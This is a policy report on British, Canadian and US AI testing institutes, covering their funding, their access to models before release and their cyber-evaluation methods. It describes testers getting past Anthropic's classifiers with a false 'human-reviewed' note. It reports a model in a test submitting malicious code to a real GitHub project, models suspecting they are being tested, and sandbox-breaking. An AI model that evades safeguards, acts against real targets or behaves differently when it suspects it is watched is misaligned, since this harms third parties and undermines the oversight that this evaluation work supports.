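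CAISI's original funding was C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. More than half of this, C$27 million, went to CIFAR to run its research programme. In 2025 the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each, which is roughly what AISI pays one mid-level researcher in a year.

The US testing centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. The Associated Press (2026) put the $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget.

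The table below converts these sums into US dollars at the rates implied by two news reports from late 2026. The rate of £1 to $1.34 comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the rate of C$1 to $0.70 comes from Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services* (2026). Populations are rounded to 69 million for the UK, 41 million for Canada and 340 million for the United States.

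| Body | Funding per year | In US dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned for 2026/27, before the new money | £60m | $80m | $1.17 |
| CAISI, average of its original funding | C$10m | $7m | $0.17 |
| US testing centre, fiscal 2026 | $10m | $10m | $0.03 |

Per resident, the UK spends about seven times as much as Canada and 40 times as much as the United States. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends about three cents a person on its main body for testing their models. The comparison is a little unfair to Canada and the United States, because Canada's CAISI can use university laboratories that the country already pays for, and the US centre sits inside a large measurement agency with its own specialists. Still, these advantages are unlikely to make up for such a large difference in spending.

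A bill from the US Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would give the centre $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, which is still only about 29 cents per US resident. He proposed the higher figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

### Did Canada's 2026 plans change CAISI's funds?

In the June 2026 strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised another C$50 million to expand CAISI, partly so that it could evaluate models. The pledge has no stated end date. If the government spreads the money over five years, as it did with the first C$50 million, CAISI will have about C$20 million a year in total, or 34 US cents per resident. AISI would still have several times as much.

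Published summaries of the November 2026 federal budget show no new money for CAISI. The AI measures listed in BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) include C$6.2 million over four years for Canada's part in an international AI partnership, and a plan to explore a "Technology Stability Board" that would assess whether advanced models are safe. The C$2 million announced in December for cybersecurity research is welcome but small.

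Canada is committing much larger sums to AI organisations outside government. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that it is investing C$150 million in LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI, alongside €100 million from Germany. Cohere, the Canadian developer that has a testing agreement with CAISI, is due to receive an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion. The federal government may therefore soon own a stake in a company that is worth many times CAISI's whole budget and whose models CAISI is supposed to help test.

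CAISI will also be expanding while the rest of the public service contracts. The government wants to cut 28,000 federal jobs by 2029. A specialised institute can be formally protected from such cuts, but hiring rules written to shrink a workforce usually make it harder to recruit quickly.

### Computing power

Testers need computing power because a single attempt at a task is weak evidence of what a model can do. They run the model many times with different instructions and tools, and a model working as an agent may spend hours on each attempt. Much of this computing happens on the developer's machines if the model is closed, but the institute has to provide the computing power for its own experiments and for testing models that anyone can download.

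AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme to build a much larger supercomputer. That figure is the value of facilities AISI shares with universities and other users, so AISI can't spend it on anything else. Priority access matters because a test that waits three weeks in a queue may finish after the model's release.

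The supply of computing power is growing. One of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025, and the government promised that year to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

Canada is further behind. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the country's computing capacity as "nascent" and promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. The November budget includes plans to help secure 500 megawatts of computing, but this is meant for Canadian technology companies. An institute that intends to evaluate models in 2027 will need computing power sooner, from a university, a cloud company or an ally.

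Developers can also supply computing power, though this somewhat reduces the recipient's independence. The UK's new biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The government itself is contributing less, £165 million. The initiative is separate from AISI, and taking the credits is sensible if the alternative is doing less. But a testing body that relied on such support would have to consider whether developers might withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

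### The ordinary regulators

Ministers expect existing regulators to deal with most AI, but these regulators have had far less money than AISI to prepare. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, a single sum for bodies that oversee fields as different as medicines and broadcasting. AISI now gets six times as much each year. In May 2024 the Commons science and technology committee judged the £10 million clearly insufficient.

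The shortage matters to AISI as well. If AISI found that a popular model gives dangerous answers about drug doses when a user phrases the question in a certain way, the health regulators could act on this finding only if they had someone who could understand it, find out which hospital products use the model, and tell the manufacturers what to fix. If Parliament creates the separate AI regulator that the Commons business committee wants, that regulator will compete with AISI, the existing regulators and the developers for the same people.

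### Signs of too little capacity

Unfilled posts are the clearest sign of staffing difficulties. Ten months after its launch, the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence had filled just over 60% of its intended permanent posts (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). The incubator is in the same department as AISI, but it builds software for public services and doesn't test frontier models, so its figure is only a rough guide to AISI's difficulties. Reports of an institute's headcount should always include the number of vacancies.

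Skipped tests are harder to spot, because an institute has little reason to disclose them. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, so the yearly number seems to have stayed about level while the technical staff more than tripled. This could be because testing an agent takes longer than putting questions to a chatbot, and because many of the new staff do research. But the totals can't show whether AISI skipped an important model for lack of time. A list of major releases, showing which ones AISI tested and for how long, would settle that without revealing anything secret.

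The other sign is reliance on developers' own results. However many people it hires, AISI may have no other source for work that happens inside a company, such as the AI research covered in its November 2026 letter. It can check a model's abilities by repeating the developer's test, but an overstretched team will be tempted to quote the developer's score instead. AISI's reports should therefore state which results its own staff have reproduced.

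## Getting access to models before release

AISI and CAISI have no legal right to see a model before its release, so they rely on developers to offer access. In September 2026, AISI learned that its access also depended on the White House.

### How much a tester can see

Testers can learn a good deal about a model's safeguards from the public version. The New York Times reported that AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Anyone with an account could attempt the same sort of attack. But the public version is a poor guide to a model's abilities, because the safeguards hide some of what it can do.

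To measure a model's ability, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) had three OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards try to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Such results show what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. AISI warned that its results don't describe the versions on public sale.

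Partly protected versions are useful too. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave British and American government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against stronger defences. The testers also saw live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect harmful exchanges. Unlike a customer, who learns only that an attempt failed, a tester with these scores can see how narrowly it failed and adjust the next one.

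Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may see only part of it. Testers who can read all of it have a better chance of finding out why a model did something. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning, which the attack alone would not have revealed (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). However, a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Google DeepMind is working with AISI on ways to monitor this reasoning, which their earlier joint paper called a "fragile" opportunity (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

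Testers who have the right to retrain a model can measure how easily someone could train away its safeguards. They can also check whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or has it but did not show it, because a little training on a task often brings out an ability the model already has. Anthropic's detailed account of what it gave the government testers does not mention this right.

It also doesn't mention the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A government that held them could run the model on its own machines, study what happens inside it, and ask it questions based on secret intelligence without showing them to the developer. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing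 their models. A government copy would also need guarding and would give thieves a second target, so developers have a good reason to refuse to share the weights.

The developer's internal records, which cover what the company saw during training and what the model did when staff used it, would probably add more than the weights and are easier to share safely. These records have become more valuable because models' outputs now more often include suspicions that they are being tested. Such suspicions appeared more often with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than with any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it relies partly on monitoring during training and transcripts of internal use to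 assess that behaviour. Outside testers without those records have to trust the company's interpretation of them.

Anthropic has shared some internal documents with AISI, including the design of its safeguards, known weaknesses and detailed rules on what its models must refuse. Companies reportedly don't tell AISI how they train their models, so it seems to know much more about the models' safeguards than about their training.

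### When access begins

In a few days before launch, testers can run prepared tests and warn the developer about an obvious flaw, but repairs can take longer. After government testers disguised harmful exchanges to get them past Anthropic's filters, the company restructured its whole safeguard system instead of fixing the single flaw, a change too large to make just before a launch. Anthropic also found that long collaboration uncovered more complicated weaknesses than single tests did, and at critical times it talked to the testers every day.

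Early access helps the government before it helps the public. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the prime minister saw the results before the public did. AISI published its findings on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The National Cyber Security Centre said the tests showed a major jump in hacking ability and that some British business networks could now be at risk, but those businesses could read AISI's evidence only after the model was on sale.

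A test before launch can come too late if the developer's staff are already using the model. Anthropic says that government testers had access at various stages of development, which is better than access only once before launch. It does not say whether any of those stages came before its staff started using the model.

### Why developers agreed

The UK's AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, who have no legal duty to provide it. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI's published totals therefore don't show how often it had access to a model before release.

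Anthropic says its relationship with AISI began with "initial consultations" and only later became regular testing. Google DeepMind says it has worked with AISI on testing since November 2023. It also promises AISI access to its private models and ideas under a research partnership begun in late 2025.

Developers get expert help in return. Government testers found, for example, that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed an exchange could get that exchange past Anthropic's classifiers. They also built a system that automatically improved its own attacks, and used it to turn a weak attack into one that worked on almost any harmful request. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

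Voluntary testing may also help companies avoid regulation, since ministers who can cite it have less need to propose a law. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though AISI had found ways round its safeguards before launch. The agreement let AISI examine the model but gave it no power over the release. The peer asked for a legal power to delay dangerous models. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that AISI had tested the model, and restated the government's preference for existing regulators.

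The government is also secretive about which developers cooperate. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Some secrecy about unreleased products is fair, but the public can't easily tell when a developer stops taking part, as one did that September.

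### September 2026

In June, the US government had already imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one Anthropic model. Anthropic shut down all access because it could not reliably enforce that rule, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). A peer told the Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The US government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

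AISI had already tested both versions, so the controls did not deny it early access, but they showed how quickly the US government could act. In July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told ministers that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models "in recent weeks" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access, according to a Financial Times story retold in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

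On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and gave it only to approved American organisations, not to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation. Others feared that only Washington would get to review frontier AI in future, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

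Byrne's committee was meanwhile struggling to get a meeting with AISI. In a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne complained that AISI had not confirmed a July request for almost two months (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The letter did not mention Mythos.

In a letter to the committee that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was a fair defence of AISI's general position, since one missing model did not mean the whole arrangement had collapsed. But the letter gave no explanation for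 the gap beyond the company's choice of customers.

The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. One official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US officials had already reviewed it.

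The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York two days earlier on a trip he used to promote AISI as a leader in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the day of their meeting, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the reported loss of access to these models as AISI's second setback in a month.

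On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan. In a speech the next day, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain" access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. "Retain" was a careful choice of word, because ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express noted. Gemini was also a careful choice of example, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

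Later tests are better evidence that, by early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were again giving AISI access to their strongest new models before release. AISI examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, and OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

It is still unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or whether American officials continue to see each model first. Even a short delay in access matters. Mythos 5.2 replaced 5.1 after about ten weeks, so a tester who waits six weeks for a model may have only a month to test it before the next one arrives.

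### What Canada has seen

There appears to be no public evidence that CAISI has tested a frontier model before its release. Canada got two other kinds of access in 2026, but neither was for pre-release testing.

In June the Canadian government joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems. Canada's access runs through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of the country's electronic intelligence agency, rather than through CAISI. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed the access in Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He said it would help cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect public services and infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Canada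 was one of about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries, and it joined almost two months after AISI published its test of the same model. The Canadian centre may well learn a lot about Mythos by using it, but looking for flaws in its own networks is a different task from testing what the model could do to other people's.

CAISI gained access to OpenAI's "protocols" only after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. Solomon met the company in March and warned it to protect children "or the hammer comes down". In April he announced that CAISI had access to all the protocols and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The protocols were presumably internal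 rules on handling dangerous users, which testing cannot reveal, and they concerned a product already on the market.

### What would have worked in September

AISI does not need a company's permission to test a model after release. It could have bought access to Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models as an ordinary customer once they went on sale in Britain. With the full safeguards in place, it could have attacked them but not properly measured the abilities behind them. A company's terms of use might also forbid such attacks. Buying access to Mythos 5.1 would not have been possible, because Anthropic did not offer the model to anyone in Britain.

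A legal duty to submit models would have had the same problem if, as seems likely, it applied only to models on sale in the UK. It might have worked for Opus 5.5, because the White House had only made a request, and a British legal duty would have given the developer a defensible reason to decline it. But the US government had used export controls in June and could have used them again. An American company that had to either break American law or stay out of the British market would almost certainly have stayed out.

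Britain could also use access to its market as leverage, such as by refusing to buy from companies that don't submit their models. Canada's experience with OpenAI suggests that a threat can work on a reluctant company, at least after a public scandal. In September, however, the obstacle was the US government. A boycott would also have hurt Britain, whose government says frontier AI has helped it deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two pilot projects. Narayan told Byrne's committee in July that he planned to secure supplies of critical technology, find more suppliers and build some of it at home, which would give Britain much more leverage over the next five years. That may be a good plan, but it was too slow to get Britain access to Mythos 5.1 by the end of September.

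An agreement with Washington is the only remedy that addresses the cause of the September gap, and lobbying there seems to have ended the gap. Cooperation between technical bodies was not enough. According to NIST, the US testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, planned in 2024 to work closely with its British counterpart when advising Anthropic and OpenAI on safety. The 2026 request came from a different office, in the White House.

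A better agreement would therefore need a commitment from the White House itself, and a deadline. American officials said they wanted time to secure their systems. Britain could accept that if AISI received each model within, say, a week of the US review starting. Under such an agreement, AISI would probably have received Mythos 5.1 in September. A president could still break the commitment, so Britain would be wise to pursue a legal duty as well, and to keep AISI ready to test whatever models it can buy.

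## Testing a model step by step

Once testers have access to a model, they have to turn a general worry, such as whether it could break into a company's network, into tasks that a computer can run and score. AISI's cyber tests from 2026 are a good example, because AISI has published a lot about them and success is easy to check. The two main models in these tests were Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested soon afterwards.

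### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Testers first choose a harmful activity the model might make easier and decide which parts of it to test. A 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI (the US testing centre's original name) and UK AISI documents the whole procedure in unusual detail. It divides hacking into nine skills, ranging from finding flaws in software to planning and carrying out a long attack. The test left out social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), so a low score would not have shown that o1 couldn't help write phishing emails.

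Most tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a random string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to hack the system to find it. A simple program can then check the answer. The instructions are short, such as "The flag is hidden at the address 'http://flag'. Can you find it?"

AISI tested o1 on 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public hacking competition, where contestants' results helped show how hard each one was. AISI's staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that o1 had seen the answers in training. Experts then rated each challenge by who could solve it: a technical non-expert, an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, a practitioner with three to ten years, or a veteran expert. The scale had two higher levels for state hackers, but AISI had no challenges that hard and only two at expert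 level.

Single challenges test a few skills in isolation, so AISI also uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can string together the many steps of a real attack. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to work its way through. One of them, The Last Ones, is AISI's 32-step, 20-hour attack on a corporate network. It spans four subnets, or separate sections of the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on systems that control industrial equipment. A range can give partial credit, so testers can see how far a model got before it failed.

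### Timing human experts

A 60% success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks, which test specific skills, and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026).

With these times, AISI can calculate a model's time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works before giving up.

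The measure is convenient but rough. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily finish others that people find hard. The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, but their human times are the least reliable. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

In chemistry and biology, testers compare scores instead of times. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used people with PhDs or equivalent experience as the baseline. They scored 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions. The best models beat that by up to 60% in relative terms, which is a score of only about 61%.

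### Building the test environment

AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, a toolkit it released in May 2024 and develops with Meridian Labs. A test in Inspect has four main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, the agent is the software that lets the model take one step after another, the tools are the programs the model may use, and the scorer marks the result. According to AISI's *Inspect*, the toolkit comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

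In a hacking challenge, the agent works in a loop. Software called a scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened. The model replies with a command, such as an instruction to scan a network. The scaffold runs the command inside an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model submits the right flag or reaches a limit. A poorly designed scaffold can make a good model fail the challenge.

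Sharing these tools saves other testers from building their own. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the evaluation company retired its own framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples, after a three-month trial of Inspect. Shared tools also make it easier for one institute to repeat another's test. A new institute needs more than Inspect, including somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to track requests to developers' models. AISI released a guide to these other needs in June 2026.

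### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers may prompt it to break a problem into parts, give it better tools, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

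How much effort testers should put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's capabilities, depends on the threat. A teenager with a chatbot subscription won't build a team of cooperating agents, but a foreign intelligence service might. AISI therefore also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different skills and resources could get out of the same model.

When testing o1, for example, staff first ran early versions of the tests on a separate development set of tasks and checked the results for problems. They needed to do this because the early version of o1 they had received often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and the software, ran the full tests, found remaining bugs, fixed those on the development set too, and ran everything again. Keeping the two sets apart matters because testers who tune their software on the final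 tasks may get a high score that doesn't carry over to other tasks.

US AISI and UK AISI did all this testing in a limited period before o1's release and expected users to find more ways to improve its performance, so their scores were a minimum for what o1 could do.

### How much text to allow

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Tokens cost money, so testers cap how many a model can use per attempt. For years the exact cap hardly mattered, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026).

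In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave the fullest account of the effect. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

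The 14-hour estimate is somewhat uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the estimate presumably comes from extending the fitted curve past the last data point. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. New models are most likely to improve on old ones at these tasks, so a low limit understates progress. For models from the past year, AISI's trend line rose about 60% more steeply with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

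In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions, and added AISI's existing cyber results. The models could use up to 30 million tokens on the five benchmarks, summarise their earlier work when the record grew too long, and make up to 999 submissions in a single attempt.

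The benefit varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
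| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only slightly, partly because their usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

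One reason for the difference may be that a hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked, while someone asking about a rash can't easily check the answer. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points to the score if the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they got no feedback. Extra computing power is therefore likely to help the hacker more, because they can keep trying until an attack works.

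Larger budgets may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents and found that larger budgets raised success on hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement when agents investigated attacks. The comparison used only one benchmark of each kind, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to test defensive work separately.

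Even where more tokens help, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four other benchmarks and found that they kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at a slowing rate. Past a certain point, a single long attempt improved no faster than a series of new attempts would have.

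AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative" budget, beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. AISI and Irregular point out that a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million. A minister might treat those two results very differently, so published scores should include the token budget until AISI has defined this minimum.

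### What a test costs

The cost of a test rises with the number of tokens the model uses per attempt. As a made-up example, suppose a suite has 78 tasks, the model attempts each one 10 times, and a million tokens cost $5. If every attempt uses 2.5 million tokens, the test costs 78 × 10 × 2.5 × $5 = $9,750. If every attempt uses 50 million, it costs $195,000.

Actual tests have been much cheaper than this. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At $10 each, the 780 attempts in the example would cost $7,800. Many attempts end early because the model finds the flag, and developers usually charge less for text that a model has already processed. This discount matters because an agent sends its whole record back to the model at every step. Because of it, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can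 turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, counts repeated text at a tenth of the weight of new text.

Still, AISI has to test many models in several fields, often more than once. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes the institute's free tool, optstop, which saves money by repeating a task only until the estimate is precise or stable enough. For example, if a model has solved a task in all of its first nine attempts, running the task fifty times is probably unnecessary.

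Irregular also suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that are already hopeless. The measure also helps in judging the threat, since a criminal who can break into a network for $50 using a model has less reason to hire a person.

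### Repeating the attempts

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next because its output is partly random, so testers run each task several times. The o1 report gives two scores for a public set of 40 hacking challenges. The model succeeded in 34.5% of its attempts, and it solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten tries, a measure known as pass@10.

Which score matters more depends on whether the attacker can keep trying after a failure. Someone looking for a flaw in stolen software can fail nine times in private, so pass@10 is the better guide. An intruder in a bank's network may get only one chance before an alarm goes off, in which case the average is more relevant.

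In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

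AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which by May had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, AISI and the US testing centre found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can now run a model that has completed the range.

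### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the task, the model's comments, the commands it ran and their output. Testers read transcripts to learn why a model failed, which a score doesn't show. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes an early study of 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks, 10 times per task.

One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. According to a longer account by AISI, it entered apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A score alone would have counted these refusals as inability, but AISI couldn't say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had never tried. Other models gave up and asked the user for help.

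Nobody can read thousands of transcripts closely, so AISI and Meridian Labs built a tool called Inspect Scout to search them. It runs scanners, small programs that often use another AI model to look for one thing at a time, such as refusals, failed attempts to use a tool, or remarks suggesting that the model has identified the task as a test. Scanners can make mistakes, so AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises users to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, and then to check a sample of its results against human judgments.

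Specialists should read some as well. For the o1 test, the American side brought in experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak.

### Reporting the result with its uncertainty

Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was 3 successes in 10 attempts, or 30%, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent and the model has a fixed true success rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely.

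The same method gives a range of 26% to 88% for the newer version's 6 successes in 10 attempts. The two ranges overlap widely, so these attempts alone don't prove that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older version never did, and this makes the improvement more believable. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%, but the testing would cost ten times as much.

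Uncertainty also comes from the choice of tasks, since a different set of 40 challenges would have given o1 a different score. US AISI and UK AISI estimated this uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tasks. For a pass@10 of 45%, the standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.50. Dividing by √39 gives 0.08, so they reported 45% plus or minus 8 points. The best rival model scored 35% plus or minus 7.6 points, so the scores alone are weak evidence that o1 was better. But o1 also solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, which is stronger evidence because the models faced the same tasks.

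These error bars don't account for the effect of a better scaffold or a bigger budget, or for differences between a simulation and the real world. AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair point about how quickly ability leads to harm, but it doesn't lower the measured ability.

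A useful test report gives the exact model version, the token budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the safeguards in place. It also lists the skills that nobody tested. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's limited ability or a poor test.

### Cheating

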